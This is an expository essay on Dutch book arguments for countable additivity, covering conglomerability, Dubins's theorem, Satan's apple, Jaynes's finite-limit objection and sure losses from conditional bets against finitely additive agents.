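Stern and Kadane show that most countably additive agents would be exposed to a sure loss if a package needed only a definite price and a definite final total in every outcome. To apply their method to a fair coin, let ticket i pay 2ⁱ/i if the first head comes on toss i, which makes its fair price 1/i. The agent buys the odd-numbered tickets and sells the even-numbered ones, in numerical order, for a net price of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, or about 0.69. In a second sequence of trades, interleaved with the first, it sells back the odd tickets and buys back the even ones, in the order one odd, two even, one odd, two even, and so on. It receives 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, or about 0.35. The two series contain the same terms, but the sum of such a series can depend on their order. The agent ends up with no tickets and has lost about 0.35.

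The final total here is the same in every outcome, so a limit on final totals would not exclude the package. Freedman's limit does exclude it, because the tickets' payouts grow without bound and the trades that cancel them come at different stages. Stern and Kadane prove that the only agents safe under the looser rule are those whose credences are countably additive and whose possibilities divide into finitely many pieces that cannot be split into smaller pieces of positive probability. Someone betting on a single roll of a die is an example. Lopez-Wild overlooks this exception in stating that every agent faces a Dutch book if all packages with definite final totals count.

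Several other restrictions separate countably additive agents from the rest. For example, Stern and Kadane prove that under Adams's restriction, countable additivity is both necessary and sufficient for safety.

| Which packages count | Which credences avoid a sure loss |
|---|---|
| Finite packages (de Finetti) | Finitely additive |
| The sizes of the gains and losses have a finite total in each outcome (Adams) | Countably additive |
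| The same, with one bound on that total for all outcomes (Beam) | Countably additive |
| The price is the same in any order and the final total is always definite (Stern and Kadane) | Countably additive |
| Running totals have one bound and approach a definite final total (Freedman) | Countably additive |
| The price and final total are definite in the given order | Countably additive, with finitely many indivisible pieces |

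These results assume that the agent has prices for a collection of events closed under "and", "or" and "not". If it has fewer prices, it can be exploitable under one restriction and safe under another. Suppose the machine's owner quotes prices only for "a number above n", starting at 0.7 for "above 1" and falling towards 0.6. Stern and Kadane's results imply that the owner is safe under the rules of Adams and Beam and under Stern and Kadane's order-independent rule, although any complete set of prices that included these would be exploitable. But the owner is exploitable under Freedman's rule, because a bookmaker can guarantee the owner a loss while keeping the running totals bounded. The bookmaker uses the reordering trick with stakes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the owner loses about 0.6 × 0.35, or 0.21.

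### Convergence in mean

Lopez-Wild proposes another way to save the argument. A package counts if it "converges in mean", meaning that the expected values of its running totals approach the expected value of the complete package. This excludes McGee's bets, where the running totals have expected values of 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the complete package is worth −1. Lopez-Wild states that under this rule, an agent faces a Dutch book if and only if its credences are not countably additive.

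The definition protects countably additive agents, but it also protects many agents who are not countably additive. Whether expected values converge depends on whose credences we use to calculate them. Each bet in the standard book is fair by the machine owner's credences, so every running total has an expected value of 0. But the complete package is a certain loss of 0.6, so its expected value is −0.6. Because the expected values of the running totals do not converge to the expected value of the complete package, the standard book does not count. Textbooks usually define convergence in mean more strictly, requiring the expected size of the difference between the running total and the final total to shrink to 0. The book fails that test too, since this expected size never falls below 0.6.

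No other package would work against this owner, who has credence 0.1 that the machine will print 1. A package that loses money in that case and never makes money in any other has a negative expected value by the owner's credences. Running totals of fair or favourable bets never have a negative expected value, so they cannot approach such a package.

The fair lottery is an exception if we count losses that have no minimum size. A reasoner who thinks the lottery is fair will be willing to give away, for each number i, a ticket that pays 1/i if i wins. The running totals all have an expected value of 0, and so does the complete package, but the package loses money whichever number wins. This works only because the reasoner has credence 0 in each number winning, so it does not establish Lopez-Wild's general claim.

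Lopez-Wild also treats convergence in mean as a limit on stakes, reasoning that real bettors have finite money. But the two conditions are different. The standard book fails to converge in mean even though its stakes are only 1. Now suppose the agent sells, for each i, a ticket that pays i if a fair coin first lands heads on toss i. The total price is 2 and the package converges in mean for a countably additive agent, but the possible payout has no upper limit.

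Freedman's restriction avoids these problems because it depends on amounts of money, not on anyone's credences. We can therefore replace convergence in mean with it in Lopez-Wild's argument. The second premise is then that agents whose credences are not countably additive face a sure loss from a package with bounded running totals, which is true. The third is that exposure to such a loss is irrational. Lopez-Wild's defence of the original third premise still applies, because a sure loss is a mark of irrationality when the agent could have avoided it, and countably additive agents avoid all losses of this kind. Countably additive agents cannot avoid McGee's book, so we can't conclude anything about their credences from their losing to it.

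### Does the bounded rule assume its conclusion?

An agent can avoid a bounded sure loss either by changing its credences or by refusing the package. De Finetti would recommend refusing. Freedman's rule excludes this option because under it the limit of a series of acceptable packages is also acceptable.

Tickets that pay 1 if the machine prints a number above n show how much this assumes. Their payouts never exceed 1, and in every outcome the payouts eventually fall to 0 as n grows. If the machine prints 50, for example, every ticket from "above 50" onwards pays nothing. Suppose that whenever the payouts of a bounded series of bets converge in every outcome, the bets' values must converge to the value of the limiting payout. The ticket prices must then fall to 0, but the owner's prices stay above 0.6. For someone whose credences are finitely additive, countable additivity is equivalent to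 requiring such prices to fall to 0 for every series of events in which each event contains the next and no outcome belongs to all of them. Freedman's rule is thus a continuity assumption, which de Finetti rejects.

Howson observes that other defences of countable additivity also need an extra assumption. Savage's axioms yield countable additivity only with a separate continuity condition, and arguments that appeal to the accuracy of credences seem to need an addition too. So the bounded rule answers McGee and Pettigrew's objection that infinite books exploit everyone, but it doesn't answer de Finetti. Its advantage is that it makes the continuity assumption easy to judge. If people think a ticket's price should fall to 0 as its payout vanishes in every outcome, they have a reason to be countably additive. De Finetti can reply that nobody holds the limiting ticket, and that each actual ticket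 still has a good chance of paying.

### Satan's apple

Arntzenius and colleagues attack a more general assumption, that an agent who judges each bet in a package favourable is committed to judging the whole package favourable. They call this the Bet Agglomeration Principle and argue that it is false for infinite packages. Their first case involves no probabilities.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and tells Eve to choose, all at once, which pieces to take. If she takes finitely many, she stays in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave. Either way, she keeps the pieces she took. She cares most about staying, and then about how much apple she eats. Satan argues that she should take piece 1 whatever else she does. If she takes finitely many other pieces, adding piece 1 gives her more apple and she still stays. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to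 leave anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave.

Suppose piece n is 1/2ⁿ of the apple, the whole apple is worth 1 to her, and staying in the Garden is worth 10. Taking only the first three pieces leaves her with 10.875, and taking only the first ten leaves her with almost 11. Taking every piece leaves her with only 1, which is less than the 10 she would have if she took none.

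Satan's reasoning would be correct with finitely many pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues compare it to choosing an outfit when one pair of trousers goes best with everything else. If there are finitely many outfits, at least one is best, and it must include those trousers, since swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. This argument does not apply to Eve because she has no best option. Adding one more piece would improve any finite set, and every infinite set is worse than taking nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not require people to take every option that is better regardless of their other choices. Eve should take a large finite number of pieces.

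Arntzenius and colleagues give the same advice to Gabriel, whose infinitely many favourable bets on God's choice of planet together lose more than a dollar. If he chooses all his bets at once, they say, he should accept some finite number, and the more the better. The drawback is that Gabriel must stop at an arbitrary point, knowing that one more bet would have been better. They reply that people may face such choices without having any strange credences. If God offered someone any finite lifespan, and they always preferred a longer one, there would be no correct number of years to pick.

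Satan's apple shows that favourable choices do not always combine into a favourable whole, but it does not refute the restricted principle behind Freedman's rule. Eve incurs a penalty only if she takes infinitely many pieces, so her final result is not the limit of her results from finite selections. In a bounded package of bets, the final total in each outcome is the limit of the running totals. McGee's book is a better counterexample in this respect because it shares this property, but its prizes are unlimited. When the package is bounded and its running totals approach the final total in every outcome, a countably additive agent can accept every bet in a favourable package and expect to gain overall. Only agents without countable additivity have to treat the whole package differently from its parts. Arntzenius and colleagues see no fault in doing so, but their examples do not show that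 someone who accepts the continuity assumption is wrong.

Their defence also depends on there being no best option. Russell and Isaacs (*Infinite Prospects*, 2020) point out that choosing an option that is sure to do worse than another is excusable when every option has this defect, as in Eve's case and McGee's. Such a choice is harder to excuse when a better option is available that no other option is sure to beat.

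Their example concerns Lin, who has a ticket for the St. Petersburg game, which pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on toss 1, $4 on toss 2, $8 on toss 3, and so on. Lin values the ticket at more than any finite sum, because a version that stops after n tosses is worth n dollars to her. Someone offers her a ticket for a separate game of the same kind, plus $100, in exchange for hers. She pays $50 for the trip to make the swap and learns on arrival that the other ticket has won $16. She would rather keep her own ticket than have $116, so she goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won. Her only strategies were staying at home, going and trading, and going and keeping her ticket. Staying at home was certain to leave her $50 better off than the strategy she followed, and no other strategy was certain to beat staying at home.

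Russell and Isaacs use such cases to defend what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, one option is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good given each event in a partition whose events all have positive probability, even if there are infinitely many events. They argue that anyone who accepts the finite version because it prevents losses like Lin's should accept the countable version for the same reason.

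Lin's credences are countably additive, and her trouble comes from the unlimited prizes. But an agent in the fair lottery who gives away contract X has no such excuse, because the prizes are limited and it had only two options, selling X or keeping it, of which keeping it was better.

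## How conditional and overall probabilities come apart

If an agent would have credence of at least 0.9 in rain after any possible barometer reading, it seems the agent should already have credence of at least 0.9. Russell and Isaacs's Countable Sure Thing Principle is the analogous principle for preferences. When there are finitely many possible readings, finite additivity guarantees that the agent's credences meet this requirement, because the overall probability of rain is a weighted average of its probabilities conditional on each reading. An agent whose credences are finitely but not countably additive can violate the requirement when there are infinitely many.

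### Two definitions

De Finetti discovered these violations in 1930 and called the missing property conglomerability. Let the events h₁, h₂, … be the cells of a partition. An agent's credences are conglomerable in that partition if, for every event E, P(E) lies between the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound of P(E | h₁), P(E | h₂), …, inclusive. For example, if E has a probability between 0.3 and 0.4 given each cell, its overall probability must also be between 0.3 and 0.4. The definition extends to quantities, such as the payout of a contract, with expected values in place of probabilities.

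Disintegrability requires P(E) to equal the average of the conditional probabilities P(E | h), weighted by the probabilities of the cells. *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle* (Stewart and Nielsen 2021) defines it using the sum of P(E | h)P(h) over all the cells. This sum can give the wrong average when credences are merely finitely additive. For example, if each possible outcome of the number machine is a cell, "some number" has probability 1 given any number and 0 given a blank. The sum is then 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, or 0.2, although the owner's credence in "some number" is 0.8.

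Dubins's average avoids this by grouping cells with the same conditional probability before weighting them. The value 1 has weight 0.8 and the value 0 has weight 0.2, so the average is 0.8. If the conditional probabilities take infinitely many values, we round them to finitely many, take the average, and repeat with finer and finer rounding.

The sum is a stricter test, because it can match P(E) for every event only if the cells' probabilities add up to 1. Stewart and Nielsen prove that, when every cell has positive probability, a probability passes this test exactly when no other probability gives every cell a higher value. This is the condition behind Easwaran's comparison of the fair and coin lotteries. Stewart and Nielsen also argue, citing Dubins, that whenever a probability fails the test, some bounded quantity has an overall expected value outside the range of its conditional expected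 values. The number machine is a counterexample, because a quantity's expected value given the exact outcome is its actual value, and its overall expected value always lies within the range of its possible values.

### Dubins's theorem

Dubins proved in 1975 that conglomerability and disintegrability are equivalent if we apply both to all bounded quantities. Disintegrability implies conglomerability because an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers averaged. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2009) give a short proof of the converse in *On the Equivalence of Conglomerability and Disintegrability for Unbounded Random Variables*.

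1. Let M be the quantity whose value throughout each cell is the expected value of X given that cell.
2. Since M is constant within a cell, X and M have the same expected value given that cell. The expected value of X − M is therefore 0 given every cell.
3. By conglomerability, the overall expected value of X − M can be neither above nor below 0, so it is 0.
4. The expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, even without countable additivity. So X has the same overall expected value as M, which is the average of the conditional expected values of X.

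The proof needs conglomerability for quantities, not just events, because X − M can take fractional values even when X is a ticket that pays 0 or 1. *Basic ideas underlying conglomerability and disintegrability* (Berti, Miranda and Rigo, 2017) shows that conglomerability for events alone is not enough. Its example divides the positive integers into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, each with positive probability, and gives the even number probability 1/3 within every pair. Some infinite family of these pairs has total probability 1/3. Averaging the conditional probabilities would give the even numbers in this family a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but in the example their probability is 1/12.

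Berti and colleagues prove that every event in their example has an overall probability within the range of its conditional ones. The overall expected value of a contract, however, can fall outside the range of its conditional expected values. Suppose a contract pays 2/3 if the winner is an even number in the chosen family, costs the holder 1/3 if it is an odd number in the family, and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected value is 0 given any pair, but −1/36 overall (1/12 × 2/3 − 1/4 × 1/3).

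Schervish and colleagues prove that the equivalence also holds for unbounded quantities with finite expected values, if the collection of quantities includes X − M whenever it includes X. They also construct a collection without this property for which the equivalence fails.

### A failure without null events

In Dubins's example of the number on the screen, the agent gives probability 1/2 to A, the hypothesis that the number came from the fair infinite lottery, and 1/2 to B, the hypothesis that it came from the lottery in which each number n has probability 1/2ⁿ. Its credences are as follows.

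| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 | Some number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| With B | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Credence in B given this result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The probability of B is 1 given every number but 1/2 overall, so the agent's credences are not conglomerable in the partition by number. The proof of Dubins's theorem locates the problem in X − M, where X is a ticket that pays 1 if B is true and M is the ticket's expected value given the number. Here M is 1 whatever the number, so X − M is −1 under A and 0 under B. The expected value of X − M is therefore 0 given every number but −1/2 overall.

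Every number in this example has positive probability, so the ordinary ratio formula determines the conditional probabilities. The failure therefore can't result from conditioning on events of probability zero, or from de Finetti and Dubins's decision to let agents specify such conditional probabilities directly.

Howson reports de Finetti's response that results like this seem paradoxical "only until we become accustomed to them". De Finetti also suggested that the agent choose a cut-off in advance, then bet on B if the number is no larger than the cut-off and on A if it is larger. With a cut-off of 10, this rule is certain to be right under A and has a 1,023/1,024 chance of being right under B, so the agent's credence that it will be right is above 0.9995. If the agent instead follows its conditional credences, it will bet on B whatever the number, and its present credence that this will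 be right is only 1/2. Howson accepts that de Finetti's rule is sound but thinks it does not remove the inconsistency between the agent's prior and conditional credences. The rule does show that, given its present credences, the agent should plan to ignore its conditional credences if the number is large.

The failure arises because the agent combines A with a hypothesis under which each number has positive probability. An agent certain of A would stay certain of A after seeing the number, if it specified its conditional credences in the natural way. Combining opinions can also remove a failure. *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1984) gives an example. Suppose the number is equally likely to be red or blue. Ann thinks red numbers come from the coin lottery and blue ones from the fair lottery, and Bob thinks the reverse.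 If they learn the number but not its colour, Ann will be certain that it is red and Bob that it is blue. Someone who gives equal weight to their opinions has the same credence in "red 3" as in "blue 3", and likewise for every other number, so this person's credence in red is 1/2 both before and after learning the number.

### Regrouping the integers

One of de Finetti's 1930 examples uses only the fair lottery. An odd number wins with probability 1/2. We can divide the tickets into the cells {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, where cell n contains 2n − 1, 4n − 2 and 4n. Each positive integer belongs to exactly one cell, and each cell has one odd number and two even ones. If the agent learns which cell contains the winner and treats the three numbers in it as equally likely, the agent's credence in "odd" will be 1/3, whichever cell it is.

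The grouping uses up the even numbers faster than the odd ones. The first three cells contain all the even numbers up to 12 but only three of the six odd ones. The numbers 7, 9 and 11 are in later cells, with even partners above 12. The grouping can continue this way because there are infinitely many even numbers, whereas with finitely many tickets they would run out.

If each cell has h odd numbers and k even ones, the probability of "odd" given any cell is h/(h + k) (Pelessoni and Vicig 2009, *Williams Coherence and Beyond*). With nine odd numbers and one even number in each cell, it is 0.9. The agent can therefore expect its credence to fall to 1/3 or rise to 0.9, depending only on how someone else groups the tickets.

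Pelessoni and Vicig show that these credences still pass de Finetti's coherence test. A finite list of bets can involve only finitely many cells, and there are both odd and even numbers outside those cells. If one of those numbers wins, all the conditional bets are called off. That leaves only the bet on "odd" at a price of 1/2, which the agent loses in at most one of the two cases. They conclude that conglomerability should not be required, since the credences in the example are natural and consistent by this standard.

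The cells here have probability zero, unlike the numbers in Dubins's example, so the agent could choose different conditional credences. It could remove the discrepancy by giving the odd number in each cell probability 1/2 and the two even ones 1/4 each. But it would then consider 1 twice as likely as 2 given that one of them won, so it would no longer treat the tickets alike.

### Two numbers, opposite conclusions

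Schervish and colleagues attribute a third example to Paul Lévy. Suppose two independent fair lotteries produce the numbers i and j, and consider the event that i is less than j. If the agent learns that i is 5, only five values of j would make the event false, and together they have probability 0. The agent therefore becomes certain that i is less than j, as it would for any other value of i. If it instead learns that j is 5, only four values of i would make the event true, so it becomes certain that i is not less than j.

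No overall credence agrees with both partitions, because the first requires a credence of 1 and the second requires 0. If the agent knows which number it will see first, it can also predict which conclusion it will reach.

Pruss (2024) describes a related game in which a player chooses a number and wins if a fair infinite lottery draws a number no larger than theirs. Whatever number the player chooses, the chance of winning is zero or infinitesimal. But if the player picks the number by a second, independent fair lottery, the chance of winning is at least 1/2, by symmetry. Pruss finds it particularly odd that choosing at random should improve the player's chances so much. Using infinitesimal probabilities instead of zero does not remove this kind of discrepancy.

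Berti and colleagues give a version of Lévy's example in which each value of i and each value of j has positive probability. One such example uses a fair coin. If it lands heads, i comes from the coin lottery and j from the fair lottery. If it lands tails, the two lotteries swap. If the agent learns that i is 5, it becomes certain that the coin landed heads, because 5 has probability 0 in the fair lottery. It also becomes certain that j is larger. If it instead learns that j is 5, it becomes certain that the coin landed tails and that i is larger. Overall, the probability that i is less than j is 1/2, because the number from the fair lottery is almost certain to be larger, and that number is equally likely to be i or j.

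### How large the gap can be

Every finitely additive probability is a mixture, with unique weights, of a countably additive part and a purely finitely additive part. A probability is purely finitely additive if, for every positive number, some countable partition has cells whose probabilities add up to less than that number. The fair lottery is purely finitely additive because the probabilities of its tickets add up to 0. In Dubins's example, B supplies the countably additive part and A the purely finitely additive part, each with weight 1/2. In the number machine, the purely finitely additive part has weight 0.6, and the probabilities of the individual outcomes add up to the remaining 0.4.

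Let β be the weight of the purely finitely additive part. The 1984 theorem of Schervish and colleagues has two halves:

- In a countable partition, the overall probability of an event can't exceed all its conditional probabilities by more than β, or fall short of them all by more than β.
- If β is positive, some event and some countable partition produce a gap as close to β as one likes.

The second half requires the agent to have credences for a collection of events closed under countable unions. If those credences take only finitely many values, the agent must also have a credence for every set of possibilities, and its conditional credences must obey the multiplication rule.

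The first half has a short proof. Suppose P(E) exceeds P(E | h) by at least b in every cell. Multiplying P(E | h) by P(h) and adding over the cells shows that the probabilities of "E and h₁", "E and h₂" and so on add up to at most P(E) − b. Together with "not E", these events form a countable partition whose probabilities add up to at most 1 − b. But the countably additive part alone contributes 1 − β to the total for any countable partition, so b is at most β.

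Dubins's example reaches the bound. The probability of A is 1/2 overall and 0 given any number, so the gap is 1/2, which equals β. If the agent's initial credence in A were 0.1, both would be 0.1.

The number machine example shows how to construct a gap when the obvious partition doesn't have one. Suppose the missing 0.6 is spread evenly, so that multiples of 1,000 receive a thousandth of it. Let E be the event that the machine prints a number above 1,020 that is not a multiple of 1,000. The owner's credence in E is at least 0.6 × 0.999, or 0.5994. A new partition groups 1,000 with the members of E from 1,021 to 2,020, 2,000 with those from 2,021 to 3,020, and so on. One further cell contains the blank and all the remaining numbers.

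Since the owner's credences halve with each number, 1,000 is over a million times as likely as all the members of E in its cell combined. The same is true of every other multiple of 1,000 in its own cell. The owner's credence in E will therefore fall from about 0.6 to less than one in a million, whichever cell contains the outcome. Using multiples of a larger number would bring the gap even closer to 0.6.

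Countably additive credences are conglomerable in every countable partition, because β is 0. Conglomerability in all countable partitions is therefore equivalent to countable additivity, although uncountable partitions raise further problems. An agent without countable additivity can still avoid failures in particular partitions, since Schervish and colleagues prove that for any finite list of countable partitions, some merely finitely additive probability is conglomerable in all of them. But this offers limited protection if someone else chooses the partition after learning the agent's credences. Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues show in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (2023) that a bookmaker can use conditional bets to turn any gap into a sure loss.

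### Jaynes on careless limits

Jaynes accepted infinite sets only as limits of finite ones, and he argued that these failures are errors of calculation. His rule in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994) is to do the arithmetic first and take the limit last. Because nonconglomerability is impossible on a finite set, he held that it is also impossible on a well-defined limit of finite sets.

Jaynes's main target was Lévy's example. Suppose i runs from 1 to M, j runs from 1 to N, and all pairs are equally likely. If M and N are both 100, the probability that i is less than j is 0.99 given that i is 1, falls steadily as i increases, and is 0 given that i is 100. The overall probability is the average of these conditional probabilities, 0.495. If M and N grow but stay equal, the conditional probability approaches 1 when i is fixed and 0 when i stays a fixed distance from its upper limit. The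 overall probability depends on the ratio of M to N. As the limits grow, it approaches 3/4 if N is twice M, and 1/4 if M is twice N. Jaynes concluded that people who start with the infinite set have discarded the ratio that determines the overall probability.

The same explanation applies to the regrouped integers. With only the tickets 1 to 12, the first three cells are complete and give "odd" a probability of 1/3. The tickets 7, 9 and 11 are each alone in an incomplete cell, where "odd" has probability 1. The complete cells contain three quarters of the tickets, so the overall probability of "odd" is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. The incomplete cells make up the difference for any finite number of tickets, but as that number grows, the tickets in them eventually all exceed any given number.

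Dubins's example is harder to dismiss because the failure still occurs under Jaynes's own procedure of doing the arithmetic on finite cases before taking the limit. We first replace the fair infinite lottery in hypothesis A with a fair lottery on the numbers 1 to N. If N is 1,000, the agent's credence in B will be about 0.99 after seeing the number 3, 0.49 after seeing 10 and 0.001 after seeing 20. If N is a million, it will be above 0.99 after seeing 10 and about 0.49 after seeing 20. As N grows, the overall probability of B stays at 1/2, while the probability of B given any particular number approaches 1. These limits equal the values in the original example. Only N grows, so taking the limit doesn't discard a ratio between growing quantities.

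Jaynes could reply that we should also take the limit of the range of the conditional probabilities. For every large N, some numbers make B very unlikely, so the range always includes 1/2. But the numbers that count against B get larger as N grows, and an infinite lottery has no such numbers. The limiting range therefore describes only agents who believe in very large finite lotteries.

Jaynes's remaining objection is to the infinite lottery itself. He regarded "finite additivity" as a disguised way of admitting uniform distributions on infinite sets, which he rejected. Rejecting them would prevent the failure, but it restricts which priors an agent may have. An agent who already has a uniform prior on an infinite set has made no mistake in calculating its conditional probabilities.

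## Sure loss from conditional bets, and what advance commitment changes

An agent whose credences are not conglomerable has two prices for a bet on the same event, one overall and one given each cell of a partition, and a bookmaker can exploit the difference. In Dubins's example of the number on the screen, the agent has credence 1/2 that the number came from A, the fair infinite lottery, and 1/2 that it came from B, the coin lottery, but credence 1 in B given any particular number.

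### The book of conditional bets

The bookmaker offers a bet against B, on which the agent gains 1 if A is true and pays 0.90 if B is true. The agent expects to gain 0.05. The bookmaker also offers, for every number, a bet on B that is void unless that number appears. If it appears, the agent gains 0.50 if B is true and pays 2 if A is true. The agent is certain of B given any number, so it sees no risk in these bets.

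| | If B is true | If A is true |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against B | −0.90 | +1 |
| Bet on B for the number that appears | +0.50 | −2 |
| Bets on B for all other numbers | void | void |
| Total | −0.40 | −1 |

The agent strictly prefers to accept each bet, yet it loses at least 0.40. The list is infinite, but only one conditional bet takes effect, so calculating the total doesn't require adding infinitely many gains and losses. No stake is larger than 2, so the objection that the prizes in McGee's book grow without limit does not apply here either.

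A bookmaker can turn any such gap into a loss. Suppose an agent has credence x in an event E, but credence of at least x + g in E given every cell. At prices it considers fair, the agent sells a ticket on E for x and buys, for each cell, a ticket on E that is void unless that cell occurs. Whichever cell occurs, its conditional ticket pays the same as the ordinary ticket, so the payouts cancel and the agent loses at least g. In Dubins's example it loses 0.5. In the fair lottery, with the numbers grouped into cells of one odd and two even, the agent buys a ticket on "odd" for 1/2, sells it for 1/3 in whichever cell occurs, and loses 1/6.

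In *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane prove that such a book exists for every failure of conglomerability in a countable partition. They also prove a converse, that if a contract's overall expected value equals the average of its conditional expected values, no choice of stakes on the contract and its conditional versions produces a uniform loss. For example, if the lottery tickets are grouped into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, "odd" has probability 1/2 both overall and within every pair, so a bookmaker gains nothing by trading "odd" across the pairs.

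The agent in Dubins's example also fails de Finetti's penalty test, which credences about the fair lottery pass even with infinitely many tickets. Suppose the agent is penalized for its credence of 1/2 in B and again for its credence of 1 in B given the number that appears. The total penalty is 0.25 if B is true and 1.25 if A is true. Reporting 0.75 both times would have reduced these totals to 0.125 and 1.125, an improvement of 0.125 in either case. The problem therefore can't come entirely from the way betting combines credences. But the result depends on the penalties being of similar size for all numbers. Schervish and colleagues show that if the conditional penalties shrink by half with each successive number, no other credences do better by a fixed amount in every outcome.

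De Finetti can still object that the list of bets is infinite. If the bookmaker stops after the conditional bets for the numbers 1 to 10, the agent values the package at about 0.30. It expects 0.05 from the bet against B and almost 0.25 from the others. It would pay 2 only if A is true and the number is 10 or less, and it gives that case credence 0. Extending the list to a million numbers changes almost nothing, because the agent still gives credence 0 to paying 2. But it values the complete list at −0.70, halfway between −0.40 and −1. This is about 1 lower because the agent would pay 2 on the complete list whenever A is true, and it gives A credence 1/2.

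### Williams and Walley

Two of de Finetti's successors, Peter Williams and Peter Walley, gave different answers to this objection. Both allowed an agent to have a lower price for buying than for selling. Williams's coherence, from 1975, tests combinations of any finite number of purchases at the agent's highest buying prices and at most one sale at such a price. The agent fails if some combination loses at least a fixed amount in every outcome where at least one of the bets is not void. Dubins's agent passes because any finite list omits some numbers, which is also why the agent with the regrouped lottery passed de Finetti's test.

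Walley's coherence, from 1991, also allows one kind of infinite sum. Berti and colleagues describe the underlying principle as saying that if, for every cell, an agent would accept a certain bet on the condition that it is void outside that cell, then the agent should accept the bet outright. Walley reasoned that the infinite sum is harmless because only one of its parts can take effect. In Dubins's example, the agent accepts "gain 0.50 if B, pay 2 if A" for each number separately, so it should accept the same bet with no condition. But that bet is worth −0.75 by the agent's overall credences. Combined with the bet against B, it guarantees a loss, so Walley's principle reduces the infinite book to two ordinary bets.

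According to *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral-statistical reliability balance in scientific inference* (2023), Walley argued that rationality requires conglomerability in every partition. He also criticised Williams's coherence for permitting sure losses. One of his examples has the same structure as Dubins's, with positive integers for numbers drawn under B and negative integers for numbers drawn under A. Pelessoni and Vicig answer that this criticism assumes conglomerability. Williams's followers don't accept the infinite sum, so they should judge their credences by a definition of loss that excludes it. This reply clears Williams's theory of contradicting itself, but it doesn't explain why someone should accept a bet conditional on each possible number and yet reject it unconditionally.

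Walley's requirement is less strict than it appears because it ignores cells with probability 0. In the fair lottery with regrouped tickets, every cell has probability 0. An agent can meet the requirement there by refusing to quote a definite price for "odd" given a cell, and violates it only if it quotes the natural price of 1/3.

The requirement also has technical drawbacks. Under Williams's coherence, an agent can always extend its prices to new bets and stay coherent, and its prices always match the lowest prices in some set of precise credences that are themselves coherent. Walley's coherence guarantees neither. The second can fail in a variant of the story of Ann and Bob, who disagree about whether the red or the blue numbers come from the fair lottery. In this variant, Bob gives a blue number n probability 2/3ⁿ instead of 1/2ⁿ, and an agent accepts a bet only if both Ann and Bob would.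 Given any number, Ann is certain that it is red and Bob that it is blue, so they agree only on conditional bets that lose money in neither case. A package of such bets can't lose, and the agent satisfies Walley's coherence. But Berti and colleagues show that Ann's credences, Bob's credences and every mixture of the two violate it.

### Three claims that conflict

Seidenfeld and Schervish's *A Conflict between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book* (1983) presents a trilemma for de Finetti and Savage, who wanted to derive the rules of belief from rational preference without requiring countable additivity. The following claims cannot all be true:

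- Standards for coherent belief reduce to standards for rational preference, as Dutch book arguments assume.
- Finitely additive credences are coherent.
- Preferences can be rational even if no prize has the same value in every possible outcome.

The third claim matters because whether a loss is uniform depends on the unit of account. Under de Finetti's test, an agent may give away contract X, which pays 1/i dollars if ticket i wins, because the loss has no minimum size in dollars. But if we measure losses in copies of X, an agent who gives one away loses exactly one unit whichever ticket wins, which is a uniform loss from a single transaction. To excuse the agent, de Finetti has to argue that dollars are the right unit because a dollar is worth the same in every outcome. The agent's choices cannot establish this, because an agent who would pay little for a dollar to be received only in a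 certain outcome might think that outcome unlikely or might value a dollar less in it.

De Finetti's easiest response is to reject the third claim and assume that prizes of fixed value exist. That protects the agent who gives away X, but not Dubins's agent, who loses at least 0.40 in dollars and is protected only by the restriction to finite lists. Rejecting the second claim leads to countable additivity. Rejecting the first means that beliefs have their own standards, and that being open to a Dutch book need not mean anything is wrong with them.

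### Two bets are enough

The bookmaker doesn't need an infinite list if he can wait for the number to appear. He first offers only the bet against B, and the agent accepts because it expects to gain 0.05. Whatever number then appears, the agent's credence in B rises to 1. The bookmaker now offers the bet on B, in which the agent gains 0.50 if B is true and pays 2 if A is true. The agent accepts, and its total loss across the two bets is either 0.40 or 1. The bookmaker makes the same second offer after every number, so he needs no information that the agent lacks.

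With finitely many possible numbers, this could not happen to an agent who updates by its conditional credences. If A were a fair lottery on the numbers 1 to 1,000, the agent would accept the second bet only when its credence in B was above 0.8, which happens only for the numbers 1 to 7. With a million tickets, it would accept only for the numbers 1 to 17. After any larger number it would refuse the second bet, and if A was true it would keep its gain of 1. In the infinite lottery, the agent accepts the second bet whatever the number is.

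The agent can foresee all this, but that alone doesn't help. Before the number appears, it values its four options as follows.

| | If B is true | If A is true | Value to the agent now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both bets | −0.40 | −1 | −0.70 |
| Accept only the first | −0.90 | +1 | 0.05 |
| Accept only the second | +0.50 | −2 | −0.75 |
| Accept neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoner would like to accept the first bet and refuse the second, but it knows that it will accept the second once it has seen the number. It is therefore choosing between −0.70 with the first bet and −0.75 without it, so it should take the first bet.

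### Binding

Arntzenius and colleagues tell a similar story about Gretel, who bets on where a dart has landed. Her credence that the dart is in a certain region is 1/3 overall but 2/3 given each cell of a partition. She first accepts a bet that pays her $2 if the dart is outside the region and costs her $3 if it is inside. After learning which cell the dart is in, she accepts a second bet that pays her $2 if the dart is inside the region and costs her $3 if it is outside, so she is certain to lose $1 overall.

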